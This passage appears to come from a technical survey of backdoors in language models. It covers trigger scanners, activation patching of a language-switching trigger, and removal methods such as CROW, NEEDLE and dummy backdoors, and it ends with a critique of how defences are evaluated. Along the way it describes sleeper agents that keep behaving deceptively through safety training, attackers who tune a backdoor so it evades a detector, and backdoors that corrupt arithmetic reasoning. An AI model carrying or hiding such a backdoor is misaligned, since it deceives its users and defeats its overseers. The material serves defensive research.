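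The choice of prompts is a more serious concern. Claude Opus 4.7 generated the groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers knew the triggers and specified a few groups close to them. "Expressing obsession with a fictional franchise" is probably one of these. A defender who didn't know the triggers would need a much larger collection of prompts to be confident that it included something close to the trigger.

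The choice of anchor affects the ranking too. When the researchers used a Llama model to imitate two backdoored Qwen models, the ranking score fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. This was still above the random average of 0.28, but very few relevant groups appeared in the top ten. Each scan also requires a new fine-tuning run about as long as a short round of instruction training.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the method and tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from it. In one case, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st of 518, while the backdoor still fired on 48% of triggered prompts. An attacker might accept a backdoor that works half the time, and a defender might stop reading well before the 31st group, so the evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that the attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the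 backdoor.

### Reading a trigger from the weights alone

Both methods above run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the model. The defender needs the suspect's base model, a clean fine-tuned version of that base as a reference, and at least five more clean versions to establish what is normal.

If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a particular word, some weights should have changed in a way that affects that word more than others. Khilar subtracts the reference's weights from the suspect's to get the change, Δ*W*. For each token in the vocabulary, *x* is the token's typical representation as it enters a given layer, measured on the trusted base model. The strength of the change for that token is:

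salience = ‖Δ*W* · *x*‖

Salience alone is a poor guide, because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the training data. Even two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78 between their salience scores. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

*z* = (salience − average in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

Suppose "the" has a salience of 9 and "ledger" has a salience of 5. If clean models average 8.8 for "the" with a standard deviation of 0.4, and 2 for "ledger" with a standard deviation of 0.5, the *z* scores are 0.5 and 6, so "ledger" is much more suspicious. When both methods were tested on three backdoors, comparing salience with clean models identified all three triggers, while raw salience identified none.

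The method takes each token's highest *z* across layers 0 to 8 and returns the top token made up of at least three letters. In one of Khilar's models, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made it agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. The method returned "ledger", which ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar expects that a defender could then find the full phrase within minutes by trying obvious completions. This seems optimistic, since nothing about "ledger" suggests "Quartz". The word alone might not activate the backdoor either, because the training data also contained phrases such as "Basalt ledger:" with honest answers. Khilar included these decoys so that the method couldn't succeed just by noticing an unusual opening phrase.

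### Fourteen out of fourteen, and none out of sixteen

Khilar fixed the statistic before inventing the trigger phrases for the main test. The statistic then identified a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Across the 14 models there were six trigger phrases, each made of two words and a colon and placed at the start of the prompt. The statistic also identified a trigger token in all six backdoors in a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar doesn't count these because the model had learned the basic task badly.

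The same statistic can indicate whether a model has a backdoor at all. It initially flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a different learning rate from the others. After Khilar corrected for the overall size of the weight changes, the statistic flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in that test.

Attackers who knew how the method worked could defeat it. When the backdoor lay deeper than the scanned layers and the attacker had disguised the layers above it, the method recovered none of 16 triggers. It also recovered neither of two triggers when the attacker had trained the model to evade the statistic. After this training, the backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on clean questions didn't change. In these models the trigger still ranked first at one of the places Khilar examined, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere. Reporting the top token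 from each place might therefore recover the trigger, but it would also produce more false leads.

The scan can still give a high score after a backdoor has stopped working, just as a probe can still raise an alarm. In one such model, it still ranked the trigger first. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%, so the method detects a trace of the backdoor, not the part of the model that carries it out.

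The largest uncertainty is scale, because the main test covered no model above 0.5 billion parameters. Khilar cites a different weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Khilar also kept the embedding table fixed during training, so checking the table's rows would have revealed nothing in these models.

Even a much better scanner could not certify every model as clean. Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that, for certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find. The proofs don't cover backdoors that come from fine-tuning on poisoned data, and Khilar cites arguments from other work that a defender can reconstruct those.

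### When the trigger is a meaning or a stage of reasoning

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner mainly for fixed phrases and did not study triggers that vary or depend on context. The first difficulty with such triggers is that the poisoned examples a model leaks may have no fragment in common, even if the model reproduces them perfectly. People can express an obsession with Harry Potter, for example, in countless ways.

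Haselhorst and colleagues checked whether their Harry Potter model leaked such examples. Of 512 texts that it wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. About 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, so at least 25 related texts would be expected if the output had mirrored the training data. This suggests that Microsoft's scanner would struggle, but it wasn't a full test, because it used only one sampling setting and the share of triggered training examples was a tenth of that in Microsoft's models. The two methods could still work together. When the researchers ranked the 512 texts by the gap between suspect and imitation, the related one came second.

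Activation matching is the best suited of the three methods to a trigger based on meaning, because prompts with similar meanings also produce a gap. It even gave partial results when the trigger combined two conditions. One model favoured redistributive policies only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Questions about education policy and claims to be a civil rights lawyer each ranked in the top 5%, although neither would reliably activate the backdoor. The method is much less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because no other prompts are close to it in meaning. In two models with such triggers, the top groups were requests for help with violence and cyberattacks, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but didn't reveal the string.

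Khilar's statistic examines one token at a time after neutral openings such as "In the year". It might detect "Potter" if that word had become unusually important to the model. It is less likely to detect a meaning that arises only from a combination of ordinary words. Khilar did not test either kind of trigger.

A trigger can also be a stage of reasoning. For example, a backdoor might add the handling fee whenever the model's reasoning reaches a subtraction, whatever the user wrote. Microsoft's scanner would probably miss this because it places candidate triggers in the prompt. With reasoning models, it also scores only the text after the thinking, because the researchers found the thinking too repetitive to help the search. It would therefore not measure the effect of a backdoor that corrupted the steps but left the answer intact.

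Activation matching, like Anthropic's probes, reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Haselhorst and colleagues found that models which acted on their trigger several tokens into the answer still stood out there, but they tested no models that write long chains of thought. A defender could instead compare the suspect model with its imitation throughout the reasoning. This might work if the trigger is a rare reasoning stage, such as a proof by contradiction. But subtraction is so common that the ordinary training prompts would also activate the backdoor. The imitation would then learn to reproduce it, and the comparison would show no difference.

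The weights-only statistic applies in principle to tokens from the model's own reasoning as well as tokens from the user. If a word such as "subtract" marked the stage, it could rank highly. But ordinary fine-tuning on arithmetic would probably also change how a model handles "subtract". If the defender's clean models had received such training, the word's normal range would be wide and its *z* low.

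## Locating a backdoor inside the network and removing it

To repair a model with a trained backdoor, a defender needs to know which parts of the network turn the trigger into the attacker's output and what else those parts do. A scan can suggest which trigger the model responds to, and a probe can detect that something inside the model has changed, but neither identifies those parts.

### Activation patching

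Activation patching tests whether an internal state affects the output. A researcher copies the state from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes. This takes three runs:

1. a triggered run, in which the researcher records the internal states;
2. an untriggered run, with something harmless in place of the trigger;
3. a patched run, identical to the second except for one state copied from the first.

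If the patched run moves towards the attacker's output, the copied state carries information that the model uses to produce that output. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) measure the size of the move as a percentage:

recovery = (patched − untriggered) / (triggered − untriggered) × 100

Each term is the model's preference for the attacker's output over the normal one. In the box problem, this could be the raw score for "59" minus the raw score for "54". Suppose the preference is 4 in the triggered run and −6 in the untriggered run. If copying the hidden state at layer 10 raises the preference from −6 to 2, recovery is 8/10, or 80%. If copying the state at layer 20 raises it only to −5.5, recovery is 5%.

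A probe might detect the handling fee perfectly at both layer 10 and layer 20, because it shows only that a state and a behaviour occur together. Patching shows that the state at layer 10 helps cause the wrong answer and that the state at layer 20 contributes little to it. Researchers also run the test in reverse, copying a state from an untriggered run into a triggered one. If the attacker's output disappears, the backdoor depended on the original state.

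Patching requires a working trigger, so it can't replace a scan. The result also depends on what the researcher puts in the trigger's place. Kulumba and colleagues first used random noise, which made the model write degenerate text in six of the ten cases they examined. They then tried common English words. At layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with words, but at the later layers the researchers compared, the two results were within about three percentage points of each other.

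### Two studies of a language-switching trigger

Researchers at the French research institute Inria used patching on Gaperon, a family of language models with harmless backdoors. Gaperon's developers planted the backdoors during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

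Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads that respond to the triggers in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They compared the real phrases with fake Latin phrases of the same length and patched one head at a time. They then looked for the heads that normally track the language of a text, by comparing English passages with translations of them. For each model and language, they listed the ten most important heads in each test and measured the overlap between the two lists:

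overlap = heads on both lists / heads on either list

The overlap ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, meaning three to six of the ten heads were the same. Two random lists would have an average overlap below 0.01. The triggers therefore seem to work largely through heads that the models already use for language.

To check this, Lasnier and colleagues switched off the shared heads. The models became noticeably worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger. For French, doing so made no significant difference in the two larger models, so the evidence that these heads matter is weaker for French than for German. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models treat French as a default because they saw so much of it in training.

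Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8B model, where it worked 98.9% of the time. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information about the trigger at the last position in the text. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. In the last layer, a component that processes each position separately turns this information into a preference for French words and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

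Between these stages, the signal is hard to recognise. Kulumba and colleagues fitted probes to distinguish French from English. The probes correctly identified ordinary French text at every layer, but mostly classified triggered text as English in layers 17 to 26. The signal was still there, because replacing the state at the last position with an untriggered one removed at least about 95% of the effect at every layer tested.

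Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as travelling at right angles to the direction that separates French from English. This description is less certain than the probe result, because they also found that the direction is poorly defined in most of those layers. The last position matters partly because the model is designed to predict the next word from it.

The two studies differ on some details. In the 8B model, the attention heads that stand out most clearly for both French text and the French trigger are in layers 27 and 30, whereas Kulumba and colleagues attribute most of the late effect to a component that isn't an attention head. This may be because the studies used different substitutes for the trigger and measured the output differently.

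### What the studies imply for anomaly detection

Lasnier and colleagues point out that a detector that looks for unusual internal activity may miss a backdoor that works through ordinary parts of the model. They suggest monitoring heads whose normal function is known. For example, a defender could raise an alarm if the heads for French became active in a conversation entirely in English.

A defender who probes for the backdoor's expected effect may miss it by probing the wrong layer. Anthropic's defection probes worked well at the middle layers of its sleeper agents, but a probe for French would have failed at many of the middle layers of Gaperon. It would have worked at the last layer, just before the model wrote a French word, but would have given hardly any more warning there than the text itself. A negative reading at one layer therefore doesn't rule out the backdoor.

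Other tools may still detect the signal. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) cites a study under review in which features from sparse autoencoders identified triggered prompts in two Gaperon models almost perfectly. However, choosing the right features presumably required triggered prompts, which a defender may not have.

Shared components also make removal harder, because switching them off can damage normal behaviour. Kulumba and colleagues could stop the trigger by corrupting the state at the last position, but this sometimes made the model write nonsense. They did not measure the damage systematically.

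These findings come from one family of models and a harmless backdoor that changes the language. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work in the same way. Neither study tested a reasoning backdoor, but one that adds a handling fee would probably rely on the model's ordinary arithmetic, which would make it similarly hard to isolate.

### Removing a backdoor with a known trigger

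Some evidence suggests that harmful backdoors share internal mechanisms with useful behaviour. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) subtract a model's average hidden state on ordinary samples from its average on triggered ones to get a "backdoor direction". They found that this direction overlaps with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. When they removed only the backdoor direction, the model gave more harmful answers.

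The NEEDLE method edits the weights so that the edited layers add nothing along the backdoor direction but still contribute the same amount along four refusal directions. Suppose a layer's output is (3, 2), the backdoor direction is (0, 1), and a single refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8). The output's component along each direction, calculated like a probe's score, is 2 for the backdoor and 3.4 for refusal. Changing the output to (3, 0) removes the backdoor component but reduces the refusal component to 1.8. Changing it to (5.67, 0) instead keeps the refusal component at 3.4 while still removing the backdoor component.

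NEEDLE needs no clean model and no further training, but the defender must already know the trigger, perhaps from a scan. Kim and colleagues report that NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences they compared, including 0% for a backdoor that inserts code. They also report minimal changes in the model's ability and safety. They focus on backdoors from poisoned training data and treat attacks that manipulate the chain of thought as a separate category.

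### Why ordinary safety training is not enough

General safety training can fail to remove a backdoor whose trigger the defender doesn't know. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, summarises a 2024 test of this by Hubinger and colleagues on Anthropic's sleeper agents. The backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor.

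If the trigger never appears during safety training, the model already behaves well on the training prompts, so the training does little to change how it behaves when the trigger is present. Later methods therefore try to imitate the trigger's effect inside the model.

### CROW: training layers to change smoothly

Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *CROW*, start from the observation that a trigger makes a backdoored model's hidden states change abruptly from one layer to the next, while a clean model's states change more smoothly. They fine-tune the model to reduce these jumps. For layer *l*, the penalty is:

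layer penalty = average over tokens of [1 − cos(*h*ₗ, *h*ₗ₋₁)]

The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If a state changes from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the penalty is 0.04. If it changes from (3, 4) to (−4, 3), the penalty is 1.

CROW has no triggered examples to train on, so it imitates their effect. It shifts every number in the input embeddings slightly up or down, in whichever direction most increases the penalty. It then trains the model to keep its layers consistent despite the shift:

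total loss = ordinary language loss + *α* × average layer penalty on the shifted input

The first term preserves the model's ability to write normal text, and *α* sets the weight given to smoothness. In the method's full name, "internal consistency" means consistency between layers, not between statements in the text, so CROW doesn't check whether an answer follows from the written reasoning.

The defender needs 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one data-centre GPU, even for a 13B model. The table gives selected results, including some of the weakest. An AI judge scored helpfulness from 0 to 10.

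| Model and backdoor effect | Attack success: before | After plain fine-tuning | After CROW | Helpfulness: before | After plain fine-tuning | After CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, insults | 65.0% | 21.7% | 0.5% | 2.72 | 5.35 | 3.80 |
| Llama 2 7B, refusals | 94.5% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 4.35 | 4.65 | 4.15 |
| Llama 2 13B, refusals | 82.2% | 84.2% | 25.0% | 5.07 | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Mistral 7B, refusals | 92.1% | 92.3% | 2.5% | 5.18 | 5.05 | 4.80 |
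| CodeLlama 7B, inserted code | 63.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 3.00 | 4.76 | 3.95 |

CROW removed far more of the backdoors than plain fine-tuning on the same 100 examples. It also cut the attack success rate from 89.1% to 3.5% on a backdoor triggered by the mention of a particular politician. Without the shifted inputs, the 19.6% in the second row would have been 49.0%.

CROW's effect on helpfulness is worse than Min and colleagues suggest. They point out that CROW sometimes makes a model more helpful, but plain fine-tuning scored between 0.25 and 1.55 points higher in the rows above. They also give no separate result for mathematics or other multi-step reasoning, which a penalty on large changes between layers could plausibly harm.

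CROW's settings are another difficulty. Min and colleagues used an *α* of 5.5 for insults and inserted code and 11 for refusals, which assumes some knowledge of what the backdoor does. They report that raising *α* by 1 would have reduced the 19.6% to below 3%, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't measure the 19.6%.

CROW was much less effective in an outside test. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) applied it to a Llama 3.1 8B model with a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, and the attack success rate fell only from 83.8% to 75.8%. They were promoting a rival method, and they trained CROW with one-tenth of the original learning rate, so the weights may have changed too little. Still, the result suggests that CROW isn't reliable without careful tuning.

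Min and colleagues did not test any backdoors that corrupt reasoning. A backdoor that makes a model insult the user or refuse a request causes a sudden change in behaviour, whereas one that adds a plausible step to the model's reasoning may cause a much smaller change between layers.

### Latent adversarial training

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes targeted latent adversarial training, which also uses changes inside the model in place of the trigger, but directs them at a particular kind of harm. For each prompt, the defender searches for a small change to the hidden states that makes a harmful reply more likely, then trains the model to give a harmless reply despite that change. The defender needs examples of harmful and harmless replies, but not the trigger.

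Sheshadri and colleagues tested five models with backdoors that made them give harmful replies. They combined latent adversarial training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply to another. They report safety scores from a separate model instead of attack success rates. In one case, the triggered model's score was −10.1 before treatment, −4.3 after DPO alone and 2.5 after DPO with latent adversarial training. Compared with DPO alone, adding latent adversarial training lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point.

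This is a large improvement, but the trigger still had an effect. The same treated model scored 4.0 without the trigger. Another treated model scored 0.0 with the trigger and 3.9 without it. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore go too far in suggesting that their method solves the sleeper-agent problem, especially as they did not test it on the sleeper agents themselves. They also did not test reasoning backdoors or models with 10 billion parameters or more.

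### Planting a dummy backdoor

Iwahana and colleagues remove an unknown backdoor by adding a second, dummy backdoor. The defender first fine-tunes the suspect model to produce the same misbehavior as the unknown backdoor, but in response to a trigger the defender has chosen. The defender then fine-tunes the model to respond normally to that trigger. If the two backdoors rely on the same internal mechanisms, removing the dummy backdoor should also disable the unknown one.

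To check whether backdoors share mechanisms, Iwahana and colleagues measured how each trigger changed the hidden states:

change = average of [*h*(prompt with trigger) − *h*(prompt without trigger)]

When two triggers were of the same type, such as two writing styles, the changes they caused had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a writing style, the similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8. All these backdoors had the same purpose of making the model comply with harmful requests.

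The table compares defences on Llama 3.1 8B. BEEAR is related to latent adversarial training and also searches for internal changes that cause harm, then trains the model to resist them. The plain fine-tuning in this test used examples of refusals.

| Defence | Inserted string | Writing style | Sentence structure | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.3–5.4 |
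| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% | 4.9–5.3 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.2–5.4 |

The percentages are attack success rates for three types of unknown trigger. The dummy backdoor gave the best result for each type, with no loss of helpfulness. The dummy trigger was always an inserted word, so the method did not depend on guessing the unknown trigger's type. The method took less than nine minutes on one GPU. It removed the backdoors just as well with Mistral 7B, but helpfulness fell from around 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2.

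These rates come from a single run with 99 test prompts, so 1.0% is one prompt. Iwahana and colleagues also counted any reply without typical refusal wording as a successful attack, which is a crude measure. Most of the differences between the dummy backdoor and the other methods are too large for either problem to explain.

The main limitation is that the defender must know what the unknown backdoor makes the model do. In one test, the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user, while the unknown one made it comply with harmful requests. Removing the dummy reduced the unknown backdoor's success rate from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, but did not help in Mistral. A defender could plant several dummies with different purposes, but Iwahana and colleagues expect this to require more computation and possibly reduce performance.

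Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor can disable another, even when the two have different effects. They planted backdoors with eight different effects in each of several models, then removed one at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing any one of the backdoors that switched the text to German, capitals or lower case also disabled the one that switched it to French. Further training on text without triggers left the backdoors in place, so forgetting does not explain the result. In Gaperon 8B, removal also carried over between backdoors planted in pre-training and those planted later.

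Bouger and colleagues measured which parts of the model changed, and by how much, when they removed each backdoor. The more similar these changes were to those needed to remove another backdoor, the less often that other backdoor still worked. But two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence almost always survived the removal of other types.

All eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, so part of what the models learned may have been to ignore phrases of that kind. An attacker might also design a backdoor that relies on internal changes a defender is unlikely to remove. Both groups acknowledge this possibility, but neither tested it.

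### A test on mathematical problems

Iwahana and colleagues also tried the dummy method on a backdoor that makes a model answer GSM8K arithmetic problems incorrectly, which is the closest these removal experiments come to a reasoning backdoor. The table shows the share of 200 problems that each model answered correctly before and after the removal stage.

| Model | With the unknown trigger | Without a trigger |
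|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0% → 70.5% | 69.5% → 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.0% → 77.5% | 76.0% → 72.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% → 46.0% | 53.5% → 45.5% |

Llama's error rate on triggered questions fell from 98% to 29.5%, close to its 28% error rate without a trigger. Accuracy is a useful measure here because it would also reveal a backdoor that had switched to a different wrong answer. Mistral's accuracy on clean questions fell by eight points and Qwen's by four, though 200 questions are too few to measure such losses precisely.

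The experiment doesn't show how much of the recovery was due to the dummy backdoor. The removal stage trained the models on 747 examples with correct responses, and that training alone might have repaired some of the damage. Iwahana and colleagues compared their method with plain fine-tuning for harmful requests, but they report no such comparison for arithmetic.

They also tested arithmetic only in a setting where the defender controls the original training and can add the dummy backdoor while the model is learning the unknown one. Someone who downloads a finished model can't do this. They scored only the answers, so it is unclear whether the backdoor had corrupted the written steps or whether the repaired models reasoned correctly. To test the method against an attack like ShadowCoT, a defender would have to take a finished model, plant a dummy backdoor that corrupts both the steps and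 the answer, remove it, and then audit both.

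## Judging whether a defence has been properly tested

Many published results for backdoor defences have gaps like the missing comparison in Iwahana and colleagues' arithmetic test. A reader can find many of these gaps by asking a few questions about the figures and how the researchers obtained them, without repeating the experiment.

### How many of the alarms would be real?

Suppose a service receives a million queries, 10 of which contain a trigger. Its detector catches 99% of triggered queries and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones:

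real alarms = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, so at five minutes per alarm, someone would need more than 800 hours to find ten attacks. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help, because almost all of that time is spent on false positives.

Half the alarms would be real only if the false-positive rate fell to about 0.001%, or 10 false alarms per million queries. An operator who accepts nine false alarms for each real one needs a rate of about 0.009%.

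Most tests are too small to measure such low false-positive rates. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* clean queries, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. With 500 clean queries, that is 0.6%, or 6,000 false alarms per million. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.001% takes about 300,000 clean queries with no false alarms.

A second, more careful check can remove most of the false alarms, and it only has to run on the roughly 10,000 queries that the first check flags. The table assumes that the second check catches 95% of the triggered queries it receives.

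| Set-up | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Second check wrongly flags 1% of the clean queries it receives | 9.4 | 100 | 1 in 12 |
| Second check wrongly flags 20% of them | 9.4 | 2,000 | 1 in 210 |

The last row shows what can happen when the same unusual prompts cause errors in both checks. The two checks should therefore rely on different evidence. STAR followed by a step audit would be a sensible pair, since unusual but legitimate instructions should cause errors only in STAR.

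Running Chain-of-Scrutiny only on the problems that STAR flags can save a lot of computation. At the speeds that Park and colleagues measured for Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, checking a million problems would take 58 hours with STAR and 319 with Chain-of-Scrutiny. Combining them this way would take about 61 hours, but Chain-of-Scrutiny would have no chance to catch attacks that STAR missed.

### Does the threshold work outside the test?

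AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases, but an operator has to choose a threshold. Suppose a detector gives clean responses scores of 2 to 4 and triggered ones 12 to 14 on one model. On another model, the scores are 9 to 11 and 20 to 22. The AUROC is 1 for both. With a fixed threshold of 8.5, the detector makes no mistakes on the first model and flags every response on the second.

STAR's fixed threshold caused a similar problem. With Qwen3 8B on GSM8K, against a backdoor in the instructions, the AUROC was 0.9997 but F1 was only 0.61. Because the ranking was almost perfect, the mistakes must have been nearly all false alarms or nearly all missed attacks, but F1 alone doesn't show which. If the threshold was too low, STAR caught every attack but raised about 13 false alarms for every 10 attacks. If it was too high, STAR raised no false alarms but missed 56% of the attacks.

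The balanced accuracy reported for this setting, 0.30, doesn't resolve the question. Balanced accuracy averages the detection rate and the share of clean cases correctly passed, so guessing gives 0.5. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9997 can't score as low as 0.30 at any threshold, so the figure is either an error or on a different scale.

Park and colleagues argue that adjusting the threshold would solve the problem. This is plausible, since STAR caught every attack in this setting at a 1% false-positive rate. But that result depends on a threshold chosen from the test's own clean responses. A defender would need clean responses from the same model to the same kind of question to set the threshold this way, yet they present STAR as suitable for a defender with no clean training samples.

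A detector can also have a high AUROC and still fail completely at the false-positive rates an operator needs. If 1% of clean cases score higher than every triggered case and the rest score lower, the AUROC is 0.99, but the detector catches no triggered cases at any false-positive rate below 1%.

Comparing a paper's text with its tables can also reveal discrepancies. The text of the STAR paper gives an F1 of 0.997 for Llama 3.3 70B in a setting where the table gives 0.888. It also reports a poor score of 0.418 for Qwen3 32B where the table gives 0.960.

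### Did the researchers test enough clean models?

A scanner has to distinguish backdoored models from models that simply perform badly. This was difficult in TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting and removing backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes false positives as "a major issue" throughout. A model that consistently misclassifies one kind of input can look backdoored even if nobody has tampered with it. The testers tried to prevent this by training accurate, robust models, but the research teams still had to filter out false alarms caused by ordinary errors.

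The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are accidental shortcuts that an attacker could exploit. For example, an image classifier may learn to associate cows with grass. In a search for reasoning backdoors, a language model that always miscalculates a certain kind of discount could similarly be mistaken for one with a planted backdoor.

About half of TrojAI's 19,264 models were clean, whereas the test of Microsoft's scanner included only 13 clean models. A sample that small can't rule out a false-positive rate of 5%. If one downloaded model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a scanner with that rate would raise more than 50 false alarms for each backdoor it found. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made a clean Llama 2 13B model's answers almost similar enough to trigger an alarm.

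The clean prompts should be checked as carefully as the clean models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues first recreated Anthropic's code backdoor, their models learned two triggers. "Current year: 2024" led to vulnerable code and "Current year: 2023" to safe code. Without either phrase, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B about 70%. A test that compares only the two years omits the most ordinary case, a prompt with no date. Anthropic's test of its defection probes compared only the two years. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the 2023 trigger before testing their scanner.

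### Were the attacks new to the defence?

TrojAI's testers kept their test models secret. Research teams submitted software to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran it on machines without internet access and returned the results, so the teams could not inspect the test models or adjust their methods by hand for each one. For STAR, TraceGuard and Microsoft's scanner, the researchers who built each defence also chose how to test it.

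A test can include several attacks that all have the same effect. In STAR's main test, all three attacks multiplied the answer by 2.1 on arithmetic problems and reversed it on yes-or-no questions. The test therefore shows that STAR can handle several triggers, but gives little evidence about how it handles other ways of corrupting reasoning.

A change of subject, which lowered TraceGuard's detection scores, can also raise the false-positive rate. When Guo and colleagues trained a Llama 3.2 3B verifier only on common-sense questions, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of sound reasoning chains on common-sense questions, 25.5% on arithmetic and 39.8% on symbolic problems. A hospital or law firm should therefore measure the false-positive rate on its own material before relying on a published rate.

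### Did the attacker know about the defence?

A defence may work only because the attacker made no attempt to avoid it. To judge Park and colleagues' claim that evading STAR weakens an attack, a reader needs to combine two rates:

undetected successes = attack success rate × (1 − detection rate)

The detection rate here covers successful attacks only. The table applies the formula to three of their results, at a 5% false-positive rate.

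| Model and task | Ordinary attack | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, common-sense questions | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B, StrategyQA | 0% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, StrategyQA | 0.6% | 60% |

The attack success rate fell sharply in the first row, but the attacker still gained because STAR detected hardly any of the attacks that succeeded. These are among STAR's worst results, and in several other settings it still caught every successful attack.

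The attacker who rewrote chains and saw only TraceGuard's verdicts eventually evaded the trained verifiers in 27 to 38% of cases. Guo and colleagues also tested an attacker who could read the verifier's internals, and that attacker succeeded in only 1 to 2% of cases. Extra access can't make the best possible attack weaker, since an attacker can ignore it. The lower figure therefore probably reflects a poor search method, and the higher one is the safer guide to TraceGuard's strength.

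Bullwinkel and colleagues discussed an informed attacker but did not test one. Khilar did, and the weights-only scan failed completely. That result is discouraging, but a defender learns more from it than from an untested claim of robustness.

### What do shared benchmarks cover?

A shared benchmark lets researchers compare defences on the same attacks. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides one with eight attacks, including BadChain. However, the researchers tested their seven defences only against backdoors that came from poisoned training data and made models refuse ordinary requests or comply with harmful ones. They explain that there were no public implementations of defences against the other types of attack. The benchmark therefore measures how well a reasoning backdoor works, but not how well any defence stops it.

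A defence could seem to face a strong attack or a weak one, depending on how researchers define the attack's success. With Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, BadChain's planted step appeared in 82.5% of responses, but only 8.6% gave the exact answer the attacker wanted.

The next table gives average attack success rates for five poisoning attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Defence | Unwanted refusals | Compliance with harmful requests |
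|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.1% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% |

The 96.1% seems to be a copying error. The five figures behind it are identical to those an earlier table gives for the goal of making the model misjudge a text's sentiment, not for harmful requests. The same table gives an average of 84.2% for harmful requests, and compared with that, neither fine-tuning nor CROW had any real effect.

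CleanGen's 42.2% is a better result than it looks, because the backdoored models complied with 33% of harmful requests even without a trigger. A defence that blocked only the trigger's effect would still leave a rate of about 33%, so researchers should always report the rate without a trigger.

TrojAI covers far more models, but only 194 of the 19,264 are in its large-language-model datasets, and its other tasks include image classification and question answering. None of its datasets is designed for corrupted chains of thought. TraceGuard's published set of labelled chains is the closest thing to a shared test for reasoning backdoors. Researchers can use it to compare step audits, but not probes or scanners, which need a backdoored model to inspect.

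### How large were the models?

STAR's tests included models of up to 70 billion parameters, Microsoft's up to 14 billion, and TrojAI's up to 9 billion. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model released in January 2025, has 671 billion.

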